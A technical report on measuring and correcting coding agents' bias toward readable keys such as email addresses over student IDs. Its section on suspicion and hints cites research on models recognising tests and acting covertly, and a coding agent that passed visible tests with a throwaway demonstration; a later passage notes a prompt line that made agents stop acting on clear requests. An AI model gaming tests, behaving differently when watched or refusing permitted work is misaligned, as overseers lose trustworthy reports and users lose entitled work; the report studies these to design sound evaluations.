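The correlation may be higher than 0.2. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two models up to 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark for agents, and measured correlations from 0.30 to 0.77. Those figures are for whether an answer was correct. The choice of a field could be more consistent or less, and a small pilot would show which. *GYROval* (2026) gives another reason to write more templates, since the usual formulas for grouped data tend to understate the error with fewer than about 50 groups.

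Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, would make repeated runs agree more but would not make the test more precise. Miller advises against it because it changes the behavior under study and can increase the variation between questions.

Twenty templates can still be enough to detect a strong bias. If the two rates vary independently, and each of the two main pairs of fields has the equivalent of 80 independent runs, agent A's c of −0.56 would have a margin of about 0.27, giving a range that excludes zero. If the same templates pushed the agent toward the readable field in both pairs, the margin could reach 0.38, and the range would still exclude zero. But a c of −0.2 would be too small to distinguish from zero with either margin. Readers who don't want to program these calculations can use *evalci* (2026), a Python library that handles grouped runs and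 estimates the number of items a comparison needs.

### Suspicion, hints and disputed answers

An agent that suspects a test may look harder for traps, which would make the bias appear smaller than it is in ordinary work. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the internal states of all six models studied distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. Evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also warns that knowledge about tests may affect a model that never mentions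 them.

Several easy precautions address the risk that agents suspect a test. Each run should start in a fresh session, because in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) the models remarked on being tested more often as one long conversation went on. The school's data should look real, with no students called "Test User 1". The experimenter can also search the agents' reasoning for suspicion, using a rubric like the one in *Value Leakage* (2026), which counts even hedged remarks such as "this might be a test". If the bias is the same in runs with and without such remarks, that is weak evidence that suspicion isn't causing it.

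The scoring checks must stay hidden from the agent. An agent that could see a check involving a purchase made from Ben's address would know exactly what to fix. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes a coding agent that had access to the tests for a software library it was asked to build. The agent passed them with a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing.

A prompt can reveal the answer without naming a field. "Match each payment to the right student" suggests that matching is difficult, and "email the student a receipt" draws attention to the address. A comment in the database or a project file that prescribes UUIDs can also reveal the answer. Testers can guard against this by showing the prompt to programmers who don't know the purpose of the test and asking what they think it is checking. If several of them mention identifiers, the prompt needs rewriting.

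People may also disagree about the right answer. For a club with 12 members who all know each other, matching by email may be adequate. If this is true of 3 of the 20 templates that the experimenter labeled "readable wrong", an agent that uses the email address only in those three would seem to choose wrongly 15% of the time despite making no mistakes.

*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, uses all the agents' solutions to a task to help decide whether they could have inferred an unstated requirement from the prompt. This works badly here because, if every agent shared the bias, their solutions would suggest that the requirement was unclear, and the experimenter would excuse the behavior the test was meant to detect. Instead, experienced programmers should label the templates before any agent runs, and the experimenter should drop those on which they disagree.

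An agent's own explanation is the least reliable evidence. *Value Leakage* reports that a model's values can shape its answers without the model mentioning them, and the same could be true of a preference for readable fields. If an agent says it matched payments by email because they had no student ID, rerunning the task with the ID added would test that explanation.

### Using Stripe's benchmark or another one

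Building hundreds of small apps with working payments is expensive, so an existing benchmark would be a convenient starting point, and Stripe's looks the most suitable. *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?* (Liang and Ho) describes its 11 environments, which have code, databases and test keys for Stripe's service. Automated graders run the finished software and inspect the records it creates at Stripe, including Checkout Sessions, where a user ID would appear. Stripe has published an initial set that others can modify.

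The benchmark would need new checks, because a grader that tests only whether a payment succeeded would pass an app that credits the wrong student. InfoQ's *Stripe Benchmark Shows AI Agents Build Integrations but Struggle with Validation* (2026) notes that many agent evaluations miss comparable problems, such as repeated requests and excessive permissions. The experimenter would also have to remove any existing code that links payments to users, since agents tend to copy what a project already does.

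Eleven environments provide far too few templates, and the tasks are long. The best runs averaged 63 turns, so 320 runs for each of the two main pairs of fields would take about 40,000 turns. The agents also have a tool for searching Stripe's documentation, where they could read about the reference field. That is realistic, but the experimenter should record which agents looked up the field.

The payment company Paddle (2026) has a benchmark of ten shorter tasks. The strongest models meet 97% of its criteria without help. That makes their skill hard to compare but is useful here, because nearly every run should produce working code that contains a choice of key. Ten task templates are again too few, and Paddle's existing checks cover correct use of its interface rather than which customer gets the goods.

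*Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Zavida et al., 2026) describes a better source for tasks that combine finished data. The system invents a company and simulates up to 66 business products it might use, including Stripe and Salesforce. By default, the simulated products share IDs for the same customer. Some can instead issue IDs in each vendor's own format, which don't match across products. A separate opaque key or an email address can then link the records. An experimenter could use these options to control which fields two products share.

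The same settings always produce the same company, so two agents can work on identical data. The data includes duplicate customers and other flaws, which make it look less like a test. But the simulators supply only the data and the interfaces, so the experimenter would still have to write the tasks and arrange for some customers to pay from a different address. For a first attempt, a few dozen small apps with an imitation payment service would take less work than any of these benchmarks. The experimenter could then use Stripe's environments to test whether the same bias appears in longer and more realistic work.

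## How to correct the bias

Nobody can yet show that a remedy reduces readability bias, because nobody has measured the bias. The evidence comes from attempts to fix related faults in agents, such as using outdated interfaces, trusting misleading names or writing code that doesn't compile. A team can still try remedies before it knows why its agent chooses email addresses over opaque identifiers, because the easiest ones target more than one cause.

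### A rule in the agent's instructions

A team should start by writing down which field identifies a person. The language school that sells lesson credits could give its agent this rule:

> Store the `student_id` of the logged-in student with every payment. Never use a name or an email address to decide who gets the credits.

The rule corrects the bias whether it comes from preference or habit, because it takes the choice away from the agent. It also helps when the payment records contain no student ID, since the agent can then comply only by changing the checkout page to send one. It doesn't help an agent that makes mistakes when copying IDs.

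Microsoft (2026) advises developers to use words such as "never" only for absolute rules. If the school has old payments without a student ID, its rule needs an exception for them, or an agent that follows it will leave them unmatched.

The rule also has to be where the agent will read it. In early 2026, Stripe ran about a dozen experiments on how to make agents use its interfaces correctly. Its engineers put notes and instruction files inside the code packages that developers install, but agents almost never opened those folders. The engineers also added warnings to the replies from Stripe's service, but agents took the data they needed and ignored the rest. When an outdated request produced an error that blocked progress, however, agents reliably corrected the request. Even then they did only what was necessary, and ignored an error message's suggestion to install Stripe's instructions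 for agents.

Instructions that the agent had already loaded also worked, and did so about 10% better when Stripe split one long file into parts that the agent could load as needed. Stripe doesn't report how often agents complied in the other experiments, and all of them concerned the use of its interfaces rather than keys. Still, the experiments suggest putting the school's rule in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents load when a session starts, rather than in a design document that the agent may never open.

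The rule's position within that file seems to matter much less. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`, which it never wrote without the instruction. Over 1,650 sessions, compliance did not detectably depend on the file's length (25 to 500 lines), the instruction's position, the number of files or a contradictory instruction in another file. The evidence of no effect is stronger for length and contradiction than for position and number of files.

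Compliance did fall as a session went on. Each additional function lowered the odds by about 5.6%. If an agent starts at 95% compliance, which is odds of 19 to 1, a steady decline at that rate over 15 more functions gives

19 × 0.944^15 = 8.0

or 89% compliance. The real decline was uneven, and much of it came in the first three or four functions. A team could have its agent write the payment code in a fresh session, though McMillan did not test this.

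Following a rule about keys also takes more thought than adding a fixed comment. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked whether agents had followed 2,053 instructions from real projects when changing the code. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% of them never. Many instructions had only one relevant change to check, but 86.2% of those with at least five were still either always or never followed. An average compliance rate is therefore a poor guide to whether agents will follow a particular rule, so the school has to check its own.

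These percentages are rough because scripts judged compliance, and in a manual check only 71.3% of the sampled scripts tested what the instruction required. The study also had no control runs without the instructions, so agents may have done some of these things anyway. Voria and colleagues recommend limiting each rule to one concrete behavior and choosing behaviors that leave a trace in the code. The school's rule meets both conditions, unlike "use robust identifiers", which meets neither.

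*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that agents followed instruction files such as AGENTS.md well but did not solve significantly more tasks. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex, because the agents failed when they lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. A rule about which fields to use as keys may help more, because Claude had the skill to fix MenuGen once Karpathy explained the fault and had only missed the problem.

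Agents copy the code around them, so the school should also fix any existing page that matches students by email. Otherwise, the agent will find working code in the project that contradicts the instruction in the file.

### Constraints and comments in the database

A database can enforce part of the rule. The school could define its table of purchases like this:

```sql
CREATE TABLE purchases (
  checkout_id  text PRIMARY KEY,
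  student_id   text NOT NULL REFERENCES students (student_id),
  payer_email  text,
  credits      integer NOT NULL
);

COMMENT ON COLUMN purchases.payer_email IS
  'Typed by the payer, who may not be the student. For receipts only.';
```

The `student_id` line makes the database reject any purchase whose student ID is missing or belongs to no student, so it catches most miscopied UUIDs. The best reason to expect it to work is that the rejection blocks the agent's progress, as the errors did in Stripe's experiments. Nobody appears to have tested whether it changes which keys agents choose.

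The constraint doesn't stop an agent from looking up a student by email and storing the ID it finds. If Ana pays from Ben's address, the agent's code stores Ben's ID, which is valid, and the database accepts it. The school can close this gap by recording the student before the payment:

1. Ana presses the button, and the server opens a checkout with the payment company, which returns a checkout ID.
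2. The server stores that ID with the student ID from Ana's login.
3. Ana pays from any address.
4. The payment company reports that the checkout has succeeded, and the server finds the purchase by its checkout ID.

No step needs the email address. An agent that can edit the table could still remove the constraint, so a person should approve changes to it.

The comment on `payer_email` is a softer remedy. It helps an agent that relies on names or hasn't accounted for who typed the address, if the comment is accurate and the agent reads it.

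*DexterSQL* (2026) describes a way to produce such comments automatically. The system gathers statistics on pairs of columns that a model might confuse. A language model then writes a note on how the columns in each pair differ and when to use each one. The system does this once per database and reuses the notes for later questions.

Giving a model more information about a database can help or hurt its performance. *BASE-SQL* (2025) tested models that translate questions into database queries and found that a richer description of the tables raised performance by 1.37%, and sample rows added another 1.5%. But *Bridging the Gap* (2025) found that listing every link between tables in the prompt lowered performance by nearly 1%. These effects are small, but they suggest that commenting on the few columns an agent could confuse is better than documenting everything.

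### Separate types for an email address and a student ID

Programming languages give each value a type, such as text or whole number, and a type checker reports values that don't fit where the code uses them. An email address and a student ID are both text, so the checker normally accepts either one in place of the other. In Python, a programmer can give them separate types:

```python
from typing import NewType

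StudentId = NewType("StudentId", str)
Email = NewType("Email", str)

def add_credits(student: StudentId, credits: int) -> None:
    ...

def on_payment(payer_email: Email, credits: int) -> None:
    add_credits(payer_email, credits)
```

The checker rejects the last line because `add_credits` takes a `StudentId` and the code passes it an `Email`. Python would run the code anyway, so the team has to accept only changes that pass the check. The error also leads the agent to look for a `StudentId` in the payment record, and its absence there shows that an earlier step failed to pass one on.

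Types alone would not have caught the MenuGen fault. An agent can write a function that takes an `Email`, searches the students and returns a `StudentId`, and the type checker will accept it. To prevent this, a team could make every search by email return a third type, such as `PossibleStudent`, that `add_credits` does not accept. An agent can also write `StudentId(payer_email)` to avoid the type error, but a reviewer can search the code for such conversions.

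There is good evidence that models generally benefit from compiler feedback. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), giving a model access to a compiler, which checks code before it runs, cut the number of faulty solutions from 948 to 334. Undefined references and syntax errors fell the most. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) reports that only 6% of the compilation errors in TypeScript code written by open-weight models were syntax errors, and that models struggle to write well-typed code. Neither experiment tested separate types for different identifiers.

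Most tools return the checker's errors to the model after it has written the code. *Generative Compilation* (2026) contrasts this with constrained decoding, which stops a model from writing invalid code. Returning errors afterward is simpler, and it is enough for the school because the school can wait for a finished function.

### Tests with another address and a namesake

Automated tests can catch a wrong lookup that the database and the type checker both accept. The school needs only a few lines for the most important case:

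```python
def test_credits_go_to_the_logged_in_student():
    ana = new_student("Ana Silva", "ana@example.com")
    ben = new_student("Ben Costa", "ben@example.com")
    buy(logged_in=ana, payer_email="ben@example.com", credits=10)
    assert balance(ana) == 10
    assert balance(ben) == 0
```

A second test should change Ana's address between two purchases, and a third should add another Ana Silva. These tests detect the error whether it comes from preference, habit or a missing ID, and the agent has to deal with the failure before it can finish.

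A team has to hide these checks from the agent when measuring the bias. If the goal is correct software, the team should show the agent most of them but keep one or two hidden to guard against code that works only for the examples in the tests. People should write the tests, or at least list the cases, because an agent that hasn't thought of a second address is unlikely to test for one. Voria and colleagues also found that agents followed instructions about testing less often than those about implementation (49.2% versus 63.6% on average).

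### Reviewing joins between systems

The remaining joins connect finished systems, where nobody can add an ID at checkout. A person should review each one, since there are usually few and each can affect every customer.

*APEX-SQL* (2026), a system that answers questions about databases, gives its model written tips, such as looking for declared links between tables, confirming that the key's values occur in both tables, and checking for missing values. A model can follow all of this sensible advice and still match records by email. The tips even list name columns among the common keys.

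A reviewer should also ask whether the matches are right. For columns that a model might confuse, *DexterSQL* measures how many rows find a partner, how many partners they have on average, and how often the columns' values agree when another key joins the tables. Applied to the invented MenuGen example, where 900 of 1,000 buyers use their own Google address and 4 use another user's, the measures give:

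| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Payments whose email address finds a user | 904 of 1,000 |
| Users found for each of those payments | 1 |
| Payments whose address agrees with the user's after a join on user ID | 900 of 1,000 |

The difference between 904 and 900 is the four payments credited to the wrong person, an error the other two measures can't detect. The comparison requires a user ID on at least a sample of payments. If no payments have one, the reviewer can contact some of the buyers.

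A team can also have a person write and check the join once, so that agents can query the combined table instead of writing the join themselves. *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026) tested a related change that simplified complex, recurring joins. In one setup, the share of correct answers rose from 81.7% to 84.5%. The change fixed a third of the 27 failures caused by wrong joins and 23% of the other 65, about 24 in all. But total failures fell by only about 14, which implies that the change also broke about 10 answers that had been correct.

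### Names and handles in tool output

Readable tool output helps an agent understand what it sees, as Anthropic found when it replaced UUIDs with meaningful text. But if a tool returns only names, the agent can refer to records only by name. This does little harm when the agent is answering a question about records it has just seen. Code, however, has to keep working for years as new records are added. If a tool shows the agent "Ana Silva, 10 credits" and no ID, the agent may write code that finds Ana by name, and that code will fail when a second Ana Silva enrolls.

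Numbering the results from zero, which Anthropic also suggests, makes them easier to read but doesn't solve this problem. Student 0 is whoever comes first in one search and may be a different student in a later one. The integers that Boundary used in place of UUIDs have the same limitation if a program reassigns them for each request.

A better tool returns a label together with a short handle that the database stores permanently and never reuses, such as "Ana Silva (S-4127)". The agent can use the label in conversation and the handle in code. This addresses copying errors and the lack of an alternative. Such handles are already common. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* reports sequential ticket and issue numbers in the documentation of tools that agents use.

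A typing error in a short handle can produce another student's valid number, but check digits reduce the risk. The school could divide the number by 97 and append the remainder. For 4127 the remainder is 53, so the handle becomes S-4127-53. If the agent swaps two digits and writes S-4217-53, the server rejects it because the remainder for 4217 is 46. This check catches any error in one digit of the number and any swap of two neighboring digits.

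The tool that changes a record could also require both the handle and the name, and reject the call if they don't match. The name would then catch a wrong handle without serving as the key, much as the street check did in the retail test. Anthropic recommends calling a parameter `user_id` rather than `user`, which would also show which of the two values belongs there. Nobody appears to have tested whether labels with handles lead agents to write better code, though the experiments with short integers suggest that agents would copy the handles accurately.

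### Training

Only training can remove a preference or habit from the model itself, and most teams have to leave that to the model's developer. One approach is to train on code with helpful names removed, so the model has to learn from what the program does. Shen and colleagues found that this made small models more robust to misleading names but somewhat worse on normal code.

Other projects have used the same idea. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) cites a classifier of programming assignments that relied too much on names until its developers trained it on obfuscated code. *ObscuraCoder* (2025) applied obfuscation earlier, during pretraining. According to *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026), ObscuraCoder's training examples replace names with placeholders that show what kind of thing was named, and the model has to reconstruct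 the original code. Le and colleagues describe another method, Cream (2023), which tries to separate the helpful influence of names from the misleading influence.

These methods change the names in programs, but readability bias concerns the values in a field. Training on names like `var0` might therefore not change how a model chooses between an email address and a student ID. More relevant training data would contain pairs of programs that differ only in which field they use as the key, with evidence of which program works. This is a proposal, and *ObscuraCoder* suggests a possible complication, since a model that learns to restore readable names from placeholders might become more inclined to produce readable text.

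Symbol tuning comes closer to teaching a model to use opaque values. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) trained four Flan-PaLM models on examples whose labels were arbitrary symbols instead of words such as "positive", so the models had to infer each label's meaning from the examples. The training used 22 datasets and about 30,000 symbols. Afterward, the models learned better from examples in new tasks, especially when the prompt had no instructions or meaningful labels. On some datasets they also recovered the ability to follow examples with reversed labels, which earlier instruction training had weakened.

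A student ID likewise gets its meaning from how a program uses it. But the symbols were answers to classification tasks, not keys, and the models are several generations old. Current agents already use opaque IDs when a task clearly requires them, so the training might not change much.

Developers could also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training favors the attempts that earn a high reward. An ordinary reward could strengthen the habit of using email addresses. If 10% of buyers use another address and the reward depends on five test purchases, a program that matches by email passes 59% of the time. The developer could instead simulate the following year, in which students change addresses, parents pay and a namesake enrolls. Over 100 purchases, the same program would credit everyone correctly with a probability of

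0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003

This program would therefore almost never earn a reward that requires every purchase to be correct. It would still earn 0.9 out of 1 if the reward were the share of correct purchases, which is a much weaker reason to change. In some tasks, the opaque field should also be the one that fails later, or the model may learn to distrust anything readable.

### When an agent prefers any random string

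Each of these remedies can go too far. An overcorrected agent might identify students by device ID, file payments under a session ID or replace the country codes in a tax table with UUIDs. It might leave a payment unmatched when the email address is the best link available. It might also create a new ID where it should reuse one, as the model in Trofimov and Novikov's pilot did for a repeated operation.

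Counting only the wrong uses of email addresses would miss all of this. Suppose the school tests an agent before and after two remedies, again using some tasks where the readable field is right (the username) and some where it is wrong (the email address). The results are invented.

| | Chooses readable when right | Chooses readable when wrong | Accuracy | Sensitivity d′ | Bias c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
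| No remedy | 95% | 30% | 82.5% | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| Rule: "Always use random IDs" | 70% | 5% | 82.5% | 2.17 | +0.56 |
| Rule: "Use an ID that stays with the student" | 94% | 10% | 92% | 2.84 | −0.14 |

"Always use random IDs" reduces the error rate in the email tasks from 30% to 5%, but it replaces one bias with an equally strong one in the opposite direction. The agent is no better at telling the two kinds of task apart. The other rule leaves more errors in the email tasks, but it improves the agent's judgment and adds almost no errors in the tasks where the readable field is right.

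The same instruction can also affect different agents in opposite ways, so a team should repeat both measurements whenever it changes models. The line that Zhao and colleagues added to the prompt made many agents stop acting on clear requests, but Gemini 3.8 Flash went from acting on 23% of clear requests to acting on all of them. It still never acted when the search counted a second match. The researchers recommend scoring wrong changes, leaks and completed tasks together, because any one of these alone can favor the wrong design.

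Once the system is running, the school can track two kinds of complaint. A student seeing someone else's credits suggests that two students' records were merged, which matching by name or email tends to cause. A student whose history has disappeared may have two records, because the agent created a new ID for someone who already had one or relied on an ID that changed. If a remedy reduces merges but split records become more common, the agent has probably overcorrected.
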